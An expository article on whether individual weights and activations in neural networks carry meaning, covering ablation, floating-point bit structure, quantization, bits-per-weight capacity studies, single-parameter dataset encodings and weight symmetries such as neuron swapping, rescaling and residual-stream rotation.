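# Whether single weights and activations in neural networks carry meaning

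## What weights and activations are, and what it would be for one to mean something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are set by training rather than by programmers. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs improve. A large language model holds billions of these numbers and computes many others each time it runs.

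The file of a trained model contains numbers without labels. People disagree about whether a single one of these numbers can mean something that a person could state in a sentence. Perhaps some can, or perhaps only patterns across many numbers have meaning, in which case one number is about as informative as one dot of ink in a printed photograph.

A weight, or parameter, is a number learned in training that sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. An activation is a number the network computes for a particular input, so activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

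### One neuron by hand

A neuron is a unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and weights of 2 and −3. Training also gives it a bias, a constant that joins the sum, here −1. For the nonlinear function, take the one that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's activation is then

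max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1).

With inputs of 3 and 1 the sum is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. With inputs of 1 and 2 the sum is 2 − 6 − 1 = −5, and the activation is 0.

### From the neuron to the transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each entry in this vector is called a residual channel. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through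 Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 residual channels.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Its several heads work in parallel. Each head computes what proportion to take from the current token and from each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture to the current token's stream. Researchers often call these proportions "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for every text.

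The second part, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and contains the neurons. Each neuron operates as the small one did, with thousands of inputs in place of two. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum over neurons,

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …,

where n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is the vector of its outgoing weights. A neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, in an amount that depends on the input. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. At that ratio a stream of 4,096 channels goes with 16,384 neurons per layer, and the weights into and out of them come to about 134 million in a single layer.

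After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual measure of how well the model predicts is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61.

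People hope to find features in the activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many entries, and this direction need not line up with any one neuron or channel.

### The complaint about inscrutable matrices

The best-known complaint about these numbers comes from the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *AGI ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would be lethal. In item 25 of the edition hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". (Floating point is the format in which computers store fractional numbers.) He argues that pictures of where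 a layer directs its attention do not help determine whether the system was planning to kill people. In item 33, he adds that someone who decoded the numbers might find contents too alien to translate into human concepts.

The complaint that a network's weights look meaningless is older than the transformer. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on the history of this complaint, finds a version in the epilogue that Minsky and Papert wrote for the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons*. The essay compares the weights to a compiled program, whose raw bytes look just as meaningless although engineers can often work out what the program does. It argues that weights nobody could write by hand may still be understandable. Though hopeful about understanding networks, the essay holds that looking at any single weight teaches nothing, because of superposition, the storage of more features than there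 are dimensions.

Some defenders of neural networks argue that big matrices may be the most readable option available. They point out that every known generally intelligent system consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Brains are harder to study than artificial networks because their cells fire asynchronously and measuring the strength of a single synapse can take a lot of work, whereas a weight file gives every value exactly. The defenders add that much of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A system that predicts all of human writing has to represent a great deal about the world, and any other system that predicted it equally well would also be hard to read.

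Critics accept parts of this reply but doubt that the subject matter explains everything, since some of the difficulty comes from how the network represents features, which share dimensions. Some would rather build systems from separate modules, such as a model of the world and a model of what is valuable, so that a reader would at least know which part to look in. Nobody has much experience interpreting asynchronous networks, so the claim that they would be harder to interpret rests largely on intuition.

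The exchange concerns whole systems and barely addresses single weights or activations, but the defenders' remark about weight files is relevant to them. An experimenter can change one weight, leave billions of others exactly as they were, and run the same input again, which no one can do with a brain.

### Local and distributed representation

The vocabulary for this question comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things. An informal note on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* suggests that "distributed representation" covers two competing strategies, composition and superposition.

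In neuroscience, the extreme case of local coding is called the "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, defines it as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as one's grandmother. The term began as a joke in a lecture by Jerome Lettvin around 1969, though the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something very similar in 1967. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers left open whether such a cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general. She also warns against treating the failure of the grandmother cell as the failure of local coding, since a unit could stand for one thing without being that selective.

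A local code is much easier to read, but Hinton and colleagues calculate that a coarse code can be more accurate with the same number of units. Suppose that binary units have to record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions. A local code divides the space into small separate zones, with one unit for each, and its accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. A coarse code uses large overlapping zones, so that every point switches on several units. Its accuracy is proportional to nrᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of a zone. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The combination of active units specifies the position far more precisely, even though each unit alone specifies it less precisely. The gain depends on sparseness, because if many points crowd together, the pattern no longer shows which combination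 of points produced it.

The same chapter says that each weight helps to store many patterns, so one cannot point to the place where the network keeps a particular memory. But a single weight may still mean something on its own, because the chapter also says that each weight stands for a "microinference", a small rule that one feature makes another more or less likely.

How good a rule a weight can be depends on the two units it connects. In an example from the chapter, the possible strings consist of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *f*, and the only words among them are *wig* and *leg*. Suppose that units for single letters feed a unit that detects words. The weight from *g* can encode that a *g* makes a word more likely, and the weight from *f* can encode the opposite. Each of the other letters, taken alone, doesn't help predict whether a string is a word, and no choice of weights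 classifies every string correctly. Adding units for the pairs *wi* and *le* makes the problem easy.

### Four things that "this number has a meaning" can assert

Someone who says that a weight or an activation has a meaning may be asserting any of the following:

- The number matters: changing it changes what the network does.
- One can say when it matters, that is, on which inputs the change makes a difference.
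- One can say what it computes, for example that it lets one input cancel another.
- The rest of the network uses it as standing for something, so that later parts treat a change in the number as a change in some property of the input.

In the small neuron, setting the weight of −3 to zero raises the activation from 2 to 5 when the inputs are 3 and 1. This single measurement establishes that the weight matters, but not when it matters. Finding that out requires the formula, which shows that, for inputs that are never negative, the weight makes a difference exactly when x₂ is above zero and x₁ is above one half. With inputs of 0 and 2, for example, the activation is 0 with or without the weight.

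The formula also shows that the weight makes each unit of x₂ cancel one and a half units of x₁. We can't tell from the neuron alone whether anything in the network stands for anything. If x₁ measures straight strokes in an image and x₂ measures curved ones, the activation might stand for the presence of an angular letter. But if no later weight multiplies the activation, it stands for nothing within the network, however closely it tracks the strokes.

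Now suppose that the inputs are mixtures. Let F be the amount of French in a text and L the amount of legal language, and let x₁ be F + L and x₂ be F − L. The sum inside the neuron becomes

2(F + L) − 3(F − L) − 1 = −F + 5L − 1.

The neuron now detects legal language, with a small deduction for French. The two strengths that describe its behavior, −1 and 5, appear nowhere among the stored weights. The weight of −3 matters as much as it did before, and removing it still changes the activation. But it is no longer the strength of any one thing, since it contributes to the strengths for both French and legal language. It affects the activation only when F and L are unequal, a condition that can be written down but is hardly a concept anyone would have had a word for.

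The question about real networks is which of these cases their numbers resemble, and it may have different answers for weights and for activations.

### Ablation and its limits

The basic test of whether a weight or activation matters is ablation. Researchers set the weight or activation to zero, or replace an activation with its average over many inputs, then run the network again and record what changes. They often measure the rise in cross-entropy loss.

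Lettvin's joke describes an imaginary ablation. As Gross retells it, a surgeon removes every cell that responds only to a patient's mother. The patient then remembers a red dress that walked around the house but cannot say who wore it, although he still understands what a mother is. Such a specific loss would show what the cells had stood for. Hinton and colleagues describe the opposite outcome in a small simulated network that had learned the meanings of 20 words through 20 intermediate units, each serving many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically made it slightly less accurate on several words. There were 140 failures in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them the network produced exactly the meaning of some other word. The unit contributed to the network's accuracy, but removing it did not reveal any single thing that it meant.

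A null result is harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues set out the usual inference for input tokens: if removing a token leaves the prediction unchanged, the token had no influence. This inference fails when something else has the same effect. With inputs of 0.4 and 2, the small neuron's activation is 0. It stays at 0 if either the weight of −3 or the bias is set to zero, but rises to 0.8 if both are. Either number is enough to keep the neuron off, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither had any influence.

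The dispute over grandmother cells faces the same difficulty. *Grandmother cells*, a paper accepted for publication in 2016, cites as evidence against such cells the lack of reported cases of people losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object. But Gross notes that there might be many cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two need not remove the percept. The lack of cases is weak evidence unless brain damage would have destroyed all the cells for that object.

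The choice of replacement value can also distort the result. If an activation normally stays close to 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and part of the damage may come from how unusual that value is. Using the average reduces this problem, though the network may rarely produce the average either. Averaging the loss also hides rare effects. If removing a weight adds 2 nats to the loss on one token in 100,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.00002 nats, and the weight would look useless unless someone checked its effect on individual tokens.

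To show that the network uses a number to represent a property, the experimenter has to take an input without the property, set the number to the value it would have if the property were present, and check that the network then behaves as if it were. Removing the number is not enough to show this.

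## How many bits of a floating-point weight the network uses

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, usually 16 or 32. Ablation replaces the weight's entire value, but an experimenter can also change or discard only a few of its bits. If a network performs just as well after every weight has lost half its bits, its performance did not depend on those bits, and an account of what the weights mean can omit them.

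### Sign, exponent and fraction

Most recent large language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits give the exponent, which fixes the size of the number to within a factor of two. The remaining seven give the fraction, also called the mantissa, which places the number within that range. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, write the value as

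(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction,

where the fraction is in binary. Subtracting 127 lets the stored exponent, which is never negative, produce numbers smaller than one. The 1 before the point takes up no storage, because a binary number in scientific notation always starts with 1.

A weight of 0.15625 is 0.00101 in binary. Moving the point three places to the right gives 1.01 × 2⁻³, or 1.25 × 2⁻³ in decimal. The number is positive, so the sign bit is 0. The stored exponent is −3 + 127 = 124, which is 01111100 in binary. The digits after the point are 01, and five zeros fill the rest of the fraction to give 0100000. The file therefore contains 0 01111100 0100000.

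The 16 bits differ enormously in how much they affect the value:

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111100 0100000 | 0.15625 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 01111100 0100001 | 0.1572265625 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111100 0100000 | −0.15625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111101 0100000 | 0.3125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111100 0100000 | about 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111100 0100000 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

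The older 32-bit format, float32, has the same eight exponent bits but 23 fraction bits. It covers the same range of sizes, and its neighboring numbers are 65,536 times closer together.

### Flipping one bit

Bits in computer memory sometimes flip by accident, and attackers can flip them deliberately by repeatedly reading neighboring rows of memory. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights to find out how much damage one flip can do. In the eight smallest, which recognize handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight in turn. In the five largest, they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the highest exponent bit. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth.

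In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable to a single bit flip. Most models had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. Flips in the exponent, especially its highest bit, caused nearly all the damage, while flips in the sign or fraction mostly did little. The direction of the flip also mattered. In one classifier of small photographs, 1,185,964 flips from 0 to 1 caused serious damage, and no flip from 1 to 0 did.

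This pattern arises because the highest exponent bit is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, and almost all the weights in these models are that small. Switching the bit on multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which makes the neuron's activation far larger than any other in the layer. A flip from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight, so it does about as much harm as deleting it. Roughly half the weights are not vulnerable because they are negative. A huge negative weight usually pushes the neuron's sum below zero, and the nonlinear function then returns 0. When Hong and colleagues switched to a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. When they capped activations at 6 in another model, the share fell from 47% to 3%.

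These experiments mostly show what happens when a weight is changed to a number like 10³⁷. The same flip in a neighboring weight would do about as much harm, so the experiments are little evidence that individual weights are critically important, though they are sometimes read that way. Weights that break a model when removed, rather than inflated, are much rarer and need separate treatment. The highest exponent bit matters to the network, but it carries almost no information about any particular weight because it has the same value in practically all of them.

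### How much information the bits carry

Shannon entropy measures how many bits a value takes on average when common values get short codes and rare values get long ones. The best code for a value that occurs with probability p is about −log₂ p bits long, and the entropy is the average of these lengths. Suppose half of a model's weights had the exponent 121, a quarter had 120, an eighth had 119 and an eighth had 118. The codes would take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for an average of 1.75, although the file stores every exponent in 8 bits.

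Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy of each part of the weights in several recent language models. The sign had close to its full 1 bit of entropy and the fraction close to its full 7, but the exponent had only about 2.6 of its 8 bits, and only around 40 of its 256 possible values occurred. A weight stored in 16 bits therefore carries about 10.6 bits of information. They gave shorter codes to common exponents, which shrank the 405-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3.1 from 812 to 551 gigabytes and left its outputs bit-for-bit identical.

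The exponent's low entropy probably reflects little more than the typical spread of weight sizes. Numbers drawn at random from a single bell curve would have exponents with an entropy of about 2.5 bits, and the figure for real models is very close to this.

The fraction's high entropy needs the same caution, because pure noise has the highest entropy. Seven full bits could hold information that the network depends on, or they could be left over from the random numbers that training started with. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, but changing the bits and testing whether the network gets worse can.

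### Rounding the weights of a trained network

Quantization stores all the weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. In a simple version, the software finds the largest weight in a group, divides the range from zero to that weight into equal steps, and rounds every weight in the group to the nearest step.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. Eight bits allow 127 steps on each side of zero, each about 0.0063 wide, so 0.15625 becomes 25 steps, or 0.1575. A smaller weight loses more of its precision. For example, 0.01 becomes two steps, or 0.0126, which is 26% too large. Four bits allow only seven steps on each side, each about 0.114 wide. The weight of 0.15625 becomes 0.114, and every weight between -0.057 and 0.057 becomes zero.

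Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark studies often find rounding to 8 bits fairly safe, but they also list exceptions. Their own method competes with rounding, which gives them a reason to look for such cases. On LLM Arena, where people compare the answers of different models, a Llama model's 8-bit version was rated 1277 on coding questions and its 16-bit version 1293. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights dropped from 48.8% to 44.3% on mathematics, science and programming tests after rounding. That experiment also rounded numbers used in the attention computation, so rounding the weights may not account for the whole drop.

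The results suggest that the finer digits of a weight help on some tasks, but far less than their share of the storage would imply. Someone interpreting a weight of 0.15625 can probably treat it as about 0.16 and miss very little.

### Bits of knowledge per weight

Another approach is to teach a network a known amount of information and see how much it can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a pronoun, all chosen at random. (The text also gave the city where the person worked, but the employer determined it.) There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Adding up the logarithms gives

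16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 + 1 ≈ 47.6 bits

per person, not counting the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on these texts and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The best models held about 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per weight, one biography took up the capacity of roughly 24 weights. They then rounded the trained weights with software based on GPTQ, a method that adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset earlier rounding errors. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, even in models that were already full, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. So the finest digits of each weight were not needed to keep the 2 bits of knowledge, but more than 4 bits were needed under that method of rounding.

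Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead of invented facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Because the tokens were random, a network could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues measured how many fewer bits were needed to write out the dataset with the trained network than without it. They then enlarged the dataset until this number stopped rising.

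The amount of data stored leveled off at around 3.6 bits per weight. One network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Morris and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because training may not find the best way to store the data.

A comparison of two number formats directly tests whether networks use extra precision. Networks trained in bfloat16 stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight, and networks trained in float32 stored an average of 3.83. The 16 extra bits in each weight therefore added about a third of a bit of storage. If training tended to store information in the late digits of weights, the gain should have been much larger. The networks in this experiment were small, with at most a few million weights, but nothing in the result suggests that large ones would behave very differently.

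The number of bits per weight depends heavily on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses it to link a model's size to the number of facts it can store. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of capacity test with random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for its own family of transformers. The training data also matters. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text consisted of biographies that appeared too rarely to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this cut the model's capacity for useful facts to about a twentieth.

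All these figures are averages, calculated by dividing a total by the number of weights, so a figure of 2 bits does not mean that a person's birth date sits in eight particular weights. Allen-Zhu and Li mention a preliminary experiment in which removing the last layer from nearly full models could erase far more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This would not happen if each weight stored its own 2 bits independently of the others.

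The figures also don't measure meaning. The networks of Morris and colleagues hold more information per weight than the ones that learned biographies, but decoding all of it would yield only a list of random tokens. On the other hand, a single bit can be quite informative. The sign of a weight shows whether one unit raises or lowers another's activation, which may be the most useful thing to know about the weight.

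### Training networks with few-valued weights

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their networks only after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training. Software that does this usually stores a more precise copy of each weight, so that many small updates can add up, and runs the network with rounded values.

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known example, BitNet b1.58. Each weight in its transformer layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, and its activations have 8 bits. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) explains that the name comes from the information in a choice among three values, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The weights carry this maximum only if the three values are equally common. If half the weights were 0 and the rest split evenly between −1 and 1, each would carry 1.5 bits.

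A BitNet model with 3 billion weights took up 2.22 gigabytes of memory and had a perplexity of 9.91. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.) A conventional model with 1.3 billion weights took up 3.34 gigabytes and had a perplexity of 11.25. The three-valued BitNet model predicted text better in less memory, but it had more than twice as many weights, which partly made up for their coarseness. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) reports that several other kinds of network trained in the same way, including simple multilayer perceptrons, did as well as 16-bit and 32-bit versions, and sometimes better.

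Since then, low-bit training has moved to larger models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. The model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run except for a small gap near the end, and the model matched the 8-bit one on other tests. The comparison doesn't include a 16-bit run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes for this format on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. More three-valued models have also appeared, and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites several families, including BitCPM-CANN and Ternary Bonsai.

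The higher-precision copy of the weights can still matter after training. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports that exporting language models with three-valued weights through bfloat16 can undo most of the changes that training at a low learning rate made to those values. This is probably because small updates move a weight only just past the point where it rounds to a different value, and rounding the copy to bfloat16 can move it back.

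The number of bits a network uses depends on its training. The networks that Allen-Zhu and Li trained with 16-bit weights needed more than 4 bits of each weight to keep all their knowledge, even with GPTQ's adjustments. Another network can learn to do similar work with three possible values per weight. Training therefore uses fine gradations in a weight when they are available, but language modeling does not seem to require them.

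### One number that encodes a whole dataset

Mathematics seems to point the other way. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one number can contain any amount of data. Steven Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) makes this point about scatter plots, which a formula with a single adjustable number can fit as closely as anyone likes. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, extends it to sounds and images. He gives the smooth formula

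f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α),

where x is a position in the dataset, τ is the number of bits of precision for each value, and α is the only parameter. With the right α, the formula produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". With other values, it draws small color pictures of animals and vehicles.

A simpler version of the trick, which Boué presents first, can be done by hand. Suppose the dataset is 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875. In binary, to three places, these are 0.101, 0.010 and 0.111. Writing the digits one after another gives

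α = 0.101010111 in binary = 0.669921875.

To decode it, multiply by 8 for each value to be skipped, throw away the whole-number part, and keep the first three binary digits of what remains:

- With no multiplication, the first three digits are 101, which gives 0.625.
- 8 × α = 5.359375. Without the 5, this is 0.010111 in binary, and its first three digits give 0.25.
- 64 × α = 42.875. Without the 42, this is 0.111 in binary, or 0.875.

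Multiplying by 8 shifts the binary digits three places to the left, just as multiplying by 1,000 shifts decimal digits. In this code, groups of digits carry the meaning. The fourth, fifth and sixth digits encode 0.25, and the size of α as a whole represents very little beyond the first value.

Trained weights probably do not work like this. If one did, it would be hopeless to ask what 0.15625 means without knowing the decoder. But the code needs far more precision than any weight has. Boué's example with 50 values of 8 bits each needs 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and 1,000 such values would need 8,000 bits. Counting the leading 1, bfloat16 has 8 significant binary digits, enough for one such value, and float32 has 24, enough for three.

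Rounding also breaks the code. The number 0.669921875 lies exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, and the usual rule rounds it up to 0.671875, which is 0.101011000 in binary. This 0.3% error in the parameter makes the decoder return 0.625, 0.375 and 0 instead of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875. Trained networks tolerate much larger rounding errors in billions of weights at once.

Gradient training would have great difficulty finding such a number. It measures how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. At 8 bits per value, changing α by about 2 × 10⁻²² takes the tenth value through its entire range, so the slope at one point is useless for predicting the loss any farther away. Any step large enough to improve the first value scrambles all the later ones. Training also estimates each step from a small random sample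 of the data, and that noise alone would be enough to destroy the late digits.

An ordinary network would need a decoder too. Its layers add up weighted inputs and have no built-in operation for discarding the whole-number part of a large product. An engineer could imitate one with enough layers and very large weights, but nothing in normal training pushes a network toward this. The small gain from float32 in the experiments of Morris and colleagues is consistent with this, since such a code would have to use the digits that float32 has and bfloat16 lacks.

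Boué uses a time series to show that the code does not generalize either. The parameter contains the recorded values but no information about later ones. He concludes that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, which seems right. His result concerns what a real number can contain, and it gives no reason to expect hidden datasets in the weights of a language model.

### A network that computed with rounding errors

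In one well-documented case, a network benefited from the limits of its number format. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network with no nonlinear function between its layers. In exact arithmetic, such a network is equivalent to a single layer, because a chain of matrix multiplications is the same as multiplying by one matrix.

Computer arithmetic is not exact near zero. The smallest ordinary positive float32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, and some software replaces any result of smaller magnitude with zero. If m is this smallest number, the correct sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and 1m is 1.9m. If the software adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9m, replaces this with zero, adds 1m, and ends up with 1m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, replaces this with zero, adds 2.5m, and ends up with 2.5m. Replacing small results with zero is a nonlinear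 function that nobody designed into the network.

To use the jump, OpenAI scaled the activations down until they were close to m. Ordinary training could not exploit it, because the software calculates gradients as if arithmetic were exact. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that work better. The network then classified 96.7% of new images of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

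It would be a mistake to read this network's weights as a chain of exact multiplications. What the weights do depends partly on the machine, because they would behave differently on hardware that handles tiny numbers in another way. This seems unlikely to be a problem for ordinary language models, since OpenAI had to push the activations down to around 10⁻³⁸ and avoid gradients to get the effect.

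### Whether a coarse weight is easier to read

A weight with only three possible values looks easier to interpret than one with many. A weight of 1 adds one unit's activation to another's input, −1 subtracts it, and 0 means there is no direct connection. The zeros are especially helpful because they rule out a direct effect. In a dense model, almost every unit has some small effect on every unit in the next layer, and it's hard to establish that a weight of 0.003 never matters. Training a network so that nearly all its weights are zero takes this advantage much further. Some people have suggested rounding the weights to 3 bits and turning the whole network into a logic circuit, though they are not sure the circuit would be easier to understand.

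The trouble is that coarse weights move the detail elsewhere. In the neuron with the sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, the two weights show directly that x₂ counts one and a half times as much as x₁. If the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, the network needs two units that both carry x₁ and three that all carry x₂, so that the neuron can compute

x₁ + x₁ − x₂ − x₂ − x₂ − 1.

Each weight is now trivial to read, but the ratio of 2 to 3 is spread across five weights, and a reader has to notice which units are copies of each other to find it. The version with finely graded weights is clearer in this case. A logic circuit would have the same problem on a huge scale.

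Coarse weights also don't determine what the units stand for. If x₁ and x₂ are again the mixtures F + L and F − L of French and legal language, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 computes (F + L) − (F − L) = 2L. It therefore responds only to legal language, though neither weight shows this.

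## Why a weight's value depends on the choice of coordinates

Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, the neuron whose inputs were mixtures of French and legal language could instead take the separate amounts of each as inputs and, with its weights adjusted to match, respond to every text in the same way. The network's behavior alone therefore can't determine what a weight's value means.

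*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) defines a universal symmetry as a rule for changing the weights that keeps the network's output the same for every input, whatever the weights' original values. Swapping neurons, rescaling them and rotating the residual stream are all universal symmetries, but they differ greatly in how much they affect the readability of a single weight.

### Swapping two neurons

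Suppose a layer has two neurons that read the same inputs and feed one output. Neuron A is the neuron from before, max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1), with an outgoing weight of 4. Neuron B computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and has an outgoing weight of −1. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, A's activation is 2 and B's is 4, so the output is 4 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 4.

The file has to list one neuron first, but the order doesn't affect the output. If A's and B's rows in the input matrix are swapped, and their outgoing weights are swapped to match, the output is still 4, but the top left entry of the input matrix changes from 2 to 1.

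A layer with n neurons has n! orderings. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, this number has almost 62,000 digits. According to *Interfaces and Modules*, reorderings are the only universal symmetries of multilayer perceptrons with generic weights, and any other symmetries come from the particular nonlinear function.

Swapping neurons does little to weaken the idea that a weight has a meaning. Each neuron keeps its weights, so 2 is still the weight from x₁ to neuron A, and only its position has changed. Because neurons can be swapped, neuron 17 in one trained model has no special connection to neuron 17 in another. Software that merges two models by averaging their weights should match up the neurons first.

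### Rescaling a neuron

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. If we multiply neuron A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, it computes max(0, 20x₁ − 30x₂ − 10) and has an outgoing weight of 0.4. With inputs of 3 and 1, its activation is now 20 instead of 2, but it still adds 8 to the output, because 0.4 × 20 = 4 × 2 = 8.

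*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. If w stands for a neuron's incoming weights, b for its bias and a for its outgoing weights, one can replace

(w, b, a) with (αw, αb, a/α)

for any positive α. This works because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). It fails for negative α, which would switch the neuron on for the inputs that used to switch it off. It also fails for most of the smooth functions that have replaced ReLU in language models.

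The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. One simple way to shrink a network is to set its smallest weights to zero. Rescaling neuron A by 10 would make its incoming weights less likely to be removed and its outgoing weight more likely to be, even though the neuron's effect on the network is unchanged. Rescaling doesn't change the signs of the weights or the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, since 2 × 4 and 20 × 0.4 are both 8.

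### Rotating the residual stream

In a residual stream with two channels, a neuron in an early layer might have outgoing weights of (1, 0), so each unit of its activation adds 1 to the first channel and nothing to the second. A neuron in a later layer with incoming weights of (1, 0) reads only the first channel. The early neuron's direct effect on the later one's sum is then 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 per unit of activation.

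Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each of them into (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is the square root of one half, rounded. The effect is then

0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The connection is as strong as before, but all four weights have changed. A reader would conclude from the original weights that the second channel plays no part in the connection, and from the rotated weights that this channel carries half of it.

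As Elhage and colleagues point out in their mathematical framework, the same thing works in a whole transformer if one rotates every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Let R be the rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, which reverses the rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Each matrix that writes to the stream changes from W_out to R W_out, and each matrix that reads from it changes from W_in to W_in Rᵀ. The product of the two stays the same:

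(W_in Rᵀ)(R W_out) = W_in W_out.

The table of starting token vectors and the final matrix that produces the logits have to rotate too. So do the biases that a layer adds to the stream, but not the biases inside the neurons.

In a network that uses RMSNorm, the most common kind of normalization layer, R has to preserve lengths because RMSNorm rescales the stream's vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (3, 4) into (−0.71, 4.95), and both vectors have length 5. Without normalization, any invertible matrix would work in place of R, with its inverse applied on the reading side.

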